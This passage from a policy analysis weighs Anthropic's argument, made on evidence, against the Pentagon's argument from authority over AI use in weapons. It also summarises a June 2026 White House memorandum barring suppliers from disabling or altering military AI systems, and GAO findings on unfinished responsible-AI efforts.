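The two sides were largely arguing about different things, Anthropic about evidence and the Pentagon about authority. Anthropic's claim is plausible for general-purpose models, which accept almost any input and therefore have no clear operating profile to test. However, it concerned only the models of early 2026, and Amodei's statement gave no error rate. The claim also does not apply to a weapon like Phalanx, which uses a few simple criteria. The Pentagon has a good practical argument too, because a supplier that can switch off its model could disable every weapon that depends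 on it at once, which would be a common-cause failure. But officials with the right to decide still need evidence to decide well, and reviewers should want a maker's warning about its own product as part of that evidence.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 has since made the Pentagon's view government policy. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes helps reliability, because an unannounced update would make earlier tests less relevant. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

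The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, so the government's own reviewers now make the judgement that Anthropic wanted to make. Directive 3000.09 relies on the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI to define what makes an AI system robust. GAO found that 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The office in charge of them had filled three of its ten posts.
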